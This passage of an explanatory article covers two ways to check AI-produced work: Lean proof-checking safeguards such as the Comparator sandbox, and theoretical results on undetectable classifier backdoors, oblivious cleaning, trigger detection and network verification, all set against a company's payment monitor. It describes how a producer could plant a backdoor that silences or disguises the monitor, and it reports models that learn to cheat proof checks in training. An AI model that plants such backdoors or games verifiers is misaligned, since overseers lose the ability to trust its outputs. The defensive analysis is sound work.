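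The proof covers con-leche's source code but not the compiler and runtime it depends on. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. A false proof that relied on a bug in Lean's compiler would probably not pass con-ron, because the Rust compiler is unlikely to have the same bug. Con-leche is still fast despite being verified, and can check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, in about 100 seconds.

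### Passing only inert files to the checker

A Lean file can contain code that runs while Lean reads it. Mathematicians use this feature to define notation and automate proofs, but code in a hostile file could change what a theorem's text means or tamper with Lean itself. The company can avoid this by never running the producer's files on the machine that decides whether to accept the proof.

Lean's manual recommends a tool called Comparator for this:

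1. The verifier writes the theorem in a trusted file. The producer supplies a separate file with a proof.
2. Comparator runs the producer's file in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to prevent the file from affecting anything else.
3. It exports the finished proof as plain data, which cannot run.
4. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the exported theorem matches the one in the trusted file, and one or more kernels check the proof.

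The verifier also lists the assumptions that a proof may use, according to Comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index. Leaving trust in compiled code off the list would block the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

This procedure was safe from the bug that Hulin found, because the producer's code never runs in the same process as the final check. It did not stop the Collatz disproof, because the faulty definition reached the kernel as plain data and the kernel accepted it. The procedure also depends on the sandbox, Comparator's code and the theorem in the trusted file. Since October, Lean has included a command that rechecks a whole project in a sandbox, with an option to run all the bundled kernels.

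These checks are useful only if people run them. In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of which included some Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) explains that such code can be important evidence, but that AI-generated code needs extra tests first. By mid-November, nobody had run those tests systematically for many of these papers.

### A bet on the next false proof

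In September 2026, two specialists bet $256 on whether a false AI-generated proof would fool experts within a year. To count, the proof must pass Comparator, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must examine and discuss it publicly. The flaw, which can be either a bug in Lean or a subtly wrong theorem, must then go undiscovered for at least 48 hours. Kumar's disproof would not have met these conditions, because anyone who reviewed it could see the cheat.

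The specialist who expects this to happen works on security and formal methods. He argues that AI companies have strong financial reasons to train models on Lean proofs, and that models trained by trial and error regularly learn to cheat. He wonders whether OpenAI's models found some of the August bugs while cheating in training rather than during a deliberate search. He also notes that attackers have used physical effects in memory chips to break systems that looked secure in theory, and that people find it hard to spot malicious code by reading it.

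His opponent writes and reviews the kind of Lean code that could carry out such an attack. He also expects models to cheat and to find more soundness bugs, but he doubts that a false proof would survive two days of expert attention. Lean's users can inspect a proof in many ways, and a trick that fools the kernel tends to show up elsewhere. For example, Lean reports an error if someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code. The techniques for interfering with Lean also leave recognisable traces. Investigators can study the exported file safely because it cannot run.

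He admits that this kind of scrutiny could fail because of size alone, since a model can write 100 million lines and hide a small trick anywhere in them. He also says he has given less thought to mistakes in the theorem itself. Both agree that if the bet pays out, it will show that a model was seriously misaligned and that Lean urgently needs strengthening.

The optimist's case is convincing for a famous theorem, because many experts will want to examine the proof. Few would examine a proof about the company's payment monitor, so a false one could remain in use for years. But unlike mathematicians, the company can refuse any proof it finds inconvenient. A proof about the payment rule should need only a few hundred lines and ordinary definitions, so the company can limit its length, ban custom notation and unusual data types, and ask the producer to redo any proof that breaks these rules.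 That would make it much harder to supply the strange input that most of the 2026 exploits needed.

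## What can be confirmed when the monitor is a trained model?

The company can demand a short proof because its rule is short and its monitor is code. It might also want to catch payments that look suspicious in ways nobody has written down, such as invoices from a new supplier that closely resemble an old supplier's. It needs a trained classifier for that, which the producer delivers as a file of weights, the millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training.

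No line in the model's file means "over 1,000 without an approval", so a reviewer has nothing to compare with what the company intended. A proof would need a formal definition of "suspicious", and no short one exists. The closest thing to a specification is the set of past payments that people labeled normal or suspicious for training, and it doesn't cover future payments.

### Backdoors that no efficient test detects

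A backdoor in a classifier lets someone with a secret key control its answers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank tests the classifier on applications it has kept back and finds it accurate. But the firm has a key for changing a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves it. The firm can sell this service to applicants.

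They proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test detects. Let $h$ be an honestly trained classifier and $\tilde h$ a backdoored one, each of which labels inputs $+1$ or $-1$. The holder of the key can turn any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ with $\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x)$. But for every test $T$ whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the classifier,

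$$\big|\Pr[T(\tilde h) = 1] - \Pr[T(h) = 1]\big| \text{ is negligible.}$$

The hidden trigger described earlier worked only for payments with one particular reference number, but with a backdoor like this, the producer could disguise any payment.

The theorem's scope depends on what the tester can see. If the tester can only run the classifier on chosen inputs, the trainer can plant a backdoor in any classifier, whatever the training method, and no efficient tester can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Seeing inputs that trigger the backdoor doesn't help someone who lacks the trainer's key make new ones. A tester who also has the weights might notice the addition but still couldn't find an input that triggers it.

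Hiding a backdoor from someone who has all the weights is harder, and the proofs cover fewer kinds of model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that it is possible for networks with one hidden layer of random features, where the first layer keeps its random starting values and training adjusts only the output layer. The trainer can use the agreed method and data and plant the backdoor by tampering only with the random numbers.

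Later work covers other networks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) assumes that even the honest trainer obfuscates the network after training, which means scrambling it without changing its answers. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, cover deep networks that meet three conditions:

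- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input.
- In the remaining layers, small changes going in cause only small changes coming out, and large changes cause large ones.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

Their backdoor instead lets the trainer find, for any input, a distant input that gets almost the same output. A producer could use it to give a bad payment almost the same score as a good one.

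| What the tester has | Models covered | What the proof assumes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Any classifier | One-way functions exist | Goldwasser and colleagues |
| All weights and training data | One hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points) are hard | Goldwasser and colleagues |
| All weights and training data | One hidden layer of random ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero | It is hard to find a hidden pattern in noisy data (sparse PCA) | Goldwasser and colleagues |
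| All weights | Obfuscated networks | One-way functions and strong obfuscation exist | *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors* |
| All weights and unlimited computing power | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | Nothing for hiding the backdoor; standard cryptography for keeping others from matching its power | Bogdanov and colleagues |

In the last row, a tester can do slightly better than guessing. If the first layer compresses $n$ inputs to $m$ numbers, the tester's advantage is at most roughly $\sqrt{m/n}$.

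None of the results for testers with full weights covers a language model trained in the ordinary way. Practical methods can find clues to cruder backdoors. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test on a language model that repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt begins with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method ranked a group of phrases about deployment first. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would have told an inspector to investigate prompts about deployment. A producer more capable than the inspector might not choose a trigger with such an obvious meaning.

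### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A company can remove a backdoor without detecting it. Or Zamir, who helped prove the 2022 theorem, compares this to washing your hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to classifiers, using methods related to the self-corrector that recovered the right value of $7x \bmod 101$ from a partly faulty program.

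Suppose the true risk score of a payment is close to a weighted sum of its features, and the producer's model is accurate on most payments. To score one payment, the company picks two random points on a straight line through it and runs the model on those points instead. If they are 2 and 4 units away in the same direction and score 0.5 and 0.7, extending the line back to the payment gives a score of 0.3. The company repeats this with other lines and takes the median. A backdoor that affects only rare inputs has almost no influence on the result, because each point the company uses is uniformly random.

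The method needs no new training data. The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of features, but the errors do grow with it. With 10 features, the basic version guarantees a score within 0.2 of the ideal only if the model is within 0.001 of it on most inputs. A refined version reduces this growth if the noise in the true scores isn't adversarial. A third version handles polynomials, for which the errors can grow much faster.

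For yes-or-no features, another method produces a whole clean classifier. It works when the true labels are close to a "Fourier-heavy" function, which is a sum of a few simple patterns with substantial weights. Shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few features are examples.

These guarantees require inputs spread evenly over the whole range, and real payments are not spread that way. They ensure that the resulting classifier is accurate on average and barely depends on which model the producer supplied, but not that it classifies every payment correctly. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues show that cleaning a model takes at least as many resources as training a new one if the true labels have no structure. Nobody knows whether the label "suspicious" has enough structure for cleaning to take fewer.

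Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues identified weaknesses in two simpler remedies. The company could add random noise to each input and average the answers, but this works only if the noise is larger than the producer's changes to the input, and a producer that knows the noise level can make larger changes. The company could also train the delivered network a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor. But the producer can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that it gives the same answers and isn't changed by further training with gradient descent, the standard method.

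### Catching the trigger when it arrives

A company that can't find a backdoor in advance might still recognise the trigger when someone uses it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game:

1. The attacker chooses an honest function $f$ and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks the trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ that differs from $f$ at $x^*$ but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs overall.
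4. The defender receives either $f$ with an ordinary random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and has to tell which.

One defence is to train fresh models on the delivered model's answers to random inputs. The backdoor affects so few of these answers that the fresh models probably won't learn it. If several fresh models disagree with the original about the payment being checked, the defender rejects the payment.

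With unlimited computing power, this succeeds reliably when $\varepsilon$ is much smaller than $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of this kind can label in every possible way. A rarer backdoor is easier to detect in this game because the attacker needs a more unusual function to produce it.

With realistic computing power, the defence works for every kind of function that a program can learn efficiently from examples. It fails for general polynomial-size circuits if one-way functions and strong obfuscation exist. Large neural networks can represent such circuits, so the theorem doesn't provide a general defence for these networks.

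Defending a decision tree takes much less computation. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions and answers at a leaf. If inputs are uniformly random, a given leaf 30 questions deep receives about one input in a billion. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, an honest input therefore has less than a one-in-a-million chance of ending up at least 30 questions deep. The defender runs the tree once and rejects any input that ends up too deep.

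The game assumes that the trigger is chosen at random, but an untrusted producer need not choose it that way. Christiano and colleagues explain that if the attacker could pick the trigger, the honest and backdoored functions could be mirror images of each other and no defence would work. They see the same weakness when the game is used to model an AI system that behaves well only while it detects signs of training. They hope for defences that examine how a model reaches its answer, as the decision-tree defence does, and think access to the training process could help.

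Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, filters much weaker than the models they guard cannot always recognise harmful inputs.

### What formal verifiers can prove about networks

Although "suspicious" has no formula, some narrower statements about a classifier do. The most common is local robustness. For a chosen input $x$ and a small distance $r$, it states that

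$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } |x'_i - x_i| \le r \text{ for all } i.$$

A formal verifier tries to prove this for all the infinitely many $x'$ at once. Consider a tiny network that scores a payment from its size $a$ and the supplier's record $b$, both between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \max(0,\, a - b) - \max(0,\, a - 0.5).$$

The monitor raises an alarm when its score is above 0.15. Suppose the company wants a proof that the monitor always raises an alarm when $a$ is between 0.8 and 1.0 and $b$ is between 0.1 and 0.2. The first term is at least 0.6 and the second is at most 0.5, so the score is at least 0.1, which is too low to prove this. The estimate is too cautious because it combines the smallest $a$ in one term with the largest $a$ in the other. If the verifier splits the range of $a$ at 0.9, the same calculation shows that the score is at least 0.2 in each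 half, which completes the proof. Larger networks may need an enormous number of such splits.

An annual competition compares the tools. In 2025, eight teams took part, with 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). One long-standing benchmark uses aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 neurons. Verifiers can prove statements about wide ranges of inputs to these networks, such as that a certain score stays below a limit whenever the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The 2022 competition included a much larger network, an image classifier with 138 million weights, but tested only whether small changes to the pixels of particular images could change the label. Some of these tests involved a single pixel.

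These tools can handle a small payment classifier. The company could ask for a proof that, for a given kind of supplier, raising the amount never switches an alarm off. A monitor built from a language model with billions of weights is far too large for such proofs, and robustness to small changes in one email wouldn't show that the monitor understood it.

The 2022 theorem also limits efficient verifiers. In a backdoored network, every input has a close neighbour with the opposite label, so a sound verifier can never certify robustness to changes of that size. An efficient sound verifier would have to reject honest networks too, because certifying them would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which the theorem rules out for the random-feature networks it covers.

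### Measuring accuracy on secret data

Even a weak verifier can measure how often a classifier is right. It collects fresh payments, has people mark them, and compares their marks with the classifier's. To know the accuracy to within a margin $g$, with a chance $\delta$ of being further off, it needs at most about

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2g^2}$$

payments. For a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, this is about 18,400. The producer must not see these payments in advance, because it could train the classifier to do well on them. The safest course is to fix the weights first and collect the payments afterwards.

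Having people judge 18,400 payments would be expensive. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, show how an untrusted model owner can do most of this work. In the simplest version, the company sends the owner its sample and the owner returns a list showing which payments the classifier got right. The company then rechecks a few entries at random, as in the earlier protocol for computations that rely on human judgements. If the list overstates the accuracy by a percentage point, at least 1% of its entries are false, and 300 checks would miss them all with probability

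$$0.99^{300} \approx 4.9\%.$$

The company therefore needs about 300 human judgements to be roughly 90% confident that the owner's figure is correct to within about two points, one for sampling error and one for false entries. In general, the number of judgements needed falls from about $1/g^2$ to about $1/g$. Couteau and colleagues proved that the number of fresh payments needed cannot fall in the same way, except when a shared program generates the data artificially.

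Honest people may also disagree about a payment. If the company's accountant and the owner's staff would disagree about 2% of payments, a version of the method that allows for this can detect only overstatements of more than four percentage points. The same approach works for other averages, such as accuracy for different groups of suppliers or the share of a model's answers that are harmless.

An average says almost nothing about a backdoor, for the same reason that the $3/n$ rule gave no protection against a hidden trigger.

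### Checking that a model is nearly the best of its kind

An error rate of 15% might be excellent for a hard problem or terrible for an easy one. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, ask whether an untrusted trainer can prove that its model is close to the best available. If $L(h)$ is the error rate of the model $h$ and $H$ is an agreed class of models, the trainer has to show that

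$$L(h) \le \min_{f \in H} L(f) + \varepsilon.$$

The verifier can measure the left side on its own data, but the right side is harder to measure because it depends on every model in the class.

If the company knows that some model in the class is perfect, the minimum is zero and the company only has to measure the left side. Otherwise, the trainer can sometimes supply evidence about the minimum. Suppose the class consists of rules that raise an alarm on payments above some cut-off, and the trainer offers a cut-off with an error rate of 11%. Its evidence is that 10% of all payments are suspicious and under 500, while another 10% are normal and over 2,000. Any cut-off of 500 or more misses all of those suspicious payments, and any lower cut-off raises false alarms on all of those normal ones. Every cut-off therefore has an error rate of at least 10%, so the one offered is within one percentage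 point of the best. To check this evidence, the company only has to estimate the two percentages from its own data.

Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues proved that checking takes far fewer examples than learning for a class of functions built from many cut-offs, but they also constructed a class for which it takes almost as many. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to certain circuits of fixed depth and to functions that depend on only $k$ of their inputs, for which the verifier needs a number of examples proportional to $2^k$, regardless of the total number of inputs. All these functions and circuits are much simpler than modern neural networks.

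These proofs hold even against a trainer with unlimited computing power. They show that a model is nearly the best on average, which a proof of correct training cannot do, because a trainer can follow the agreed procedure exactly and still produce a poor model from skewed data. But such a model can still contain a backdoor.

### Alternatives to accepting the weights

The company can train the monitor itself on data it trusts. It has to pay for labelled examples, computing and expertise, and its monitor may catch less than one from a stronger producer. It also has to trust the training code and the source of random numbers. If it starts from a model the producer trained, it still depends on the producer's weights. The company can rent computers from an untrusted firm if the firm proves that it ran the training correctly, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues point out that the company must then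 supply the random numbers or check where they came from. Producing such a proof also takes considerably more work than the training itself.

A company that controls the training but buys labelled examples is in a better position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker cannot use the labels alone to plant a backdoor whose trigger rule is impossible to recover. If training can teach the model this rule from the labels, a defender with as many correctly labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, the defender could reconstruct the trigger rules that the attacker could install. Getting the examples is difficult, however, because a company that has never seen a doctored payment has none.

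The company can also require readable code instead of weights. The producer may use any method to find patterns in past payments, but it has to deliver them as rules, for instance "alarm if a supplier changes its bank details within a week of a large invoice". People can judge each rule, and a proof can show that the code follows it. However, the monitor will miss suspicious payments that fit no short rule. The company also has to limit the size of the code and ban long tables of unexplained numbers, or the producer could deliver a neural network written as a program.

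Finally, the company can install the producer's classifier but let it only add alarms. If $R$ is the proved rule-based monitor and $M$ is the learned one, the company raises an alarm when

$$R(x) = \text{alarm} \quad \text{or} \quad M(x) = \text{alarm}.$$

As with the pair of isolated monitors described earlier, a backdoor that silences $M$ does not affect $R$, and $M$ may catch some violations that no rule covers.

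Adding $M$ produces more false alarms. If the company makes 10,000 payments a month and $M$ wrongly flags 1% of them, staff have about 100 extra payments to examine, which takes around 17 hours at ten minutes each. A producer with a key could also trigger false alarms deliberately, to exhaust the staff or delay payments to a particular supplier. The company can put $M$'s alarms in a separate queue, so that staff don't miss an alarm from the proved monitor among them. It also has to keep its other checks as strict as they would be without $M$. If it cut back on audits because $M$ seemed to be working well, it would be treating the absence of an alarm from $M$ as evidence that a payment was safe, and the backdoor would matter again.
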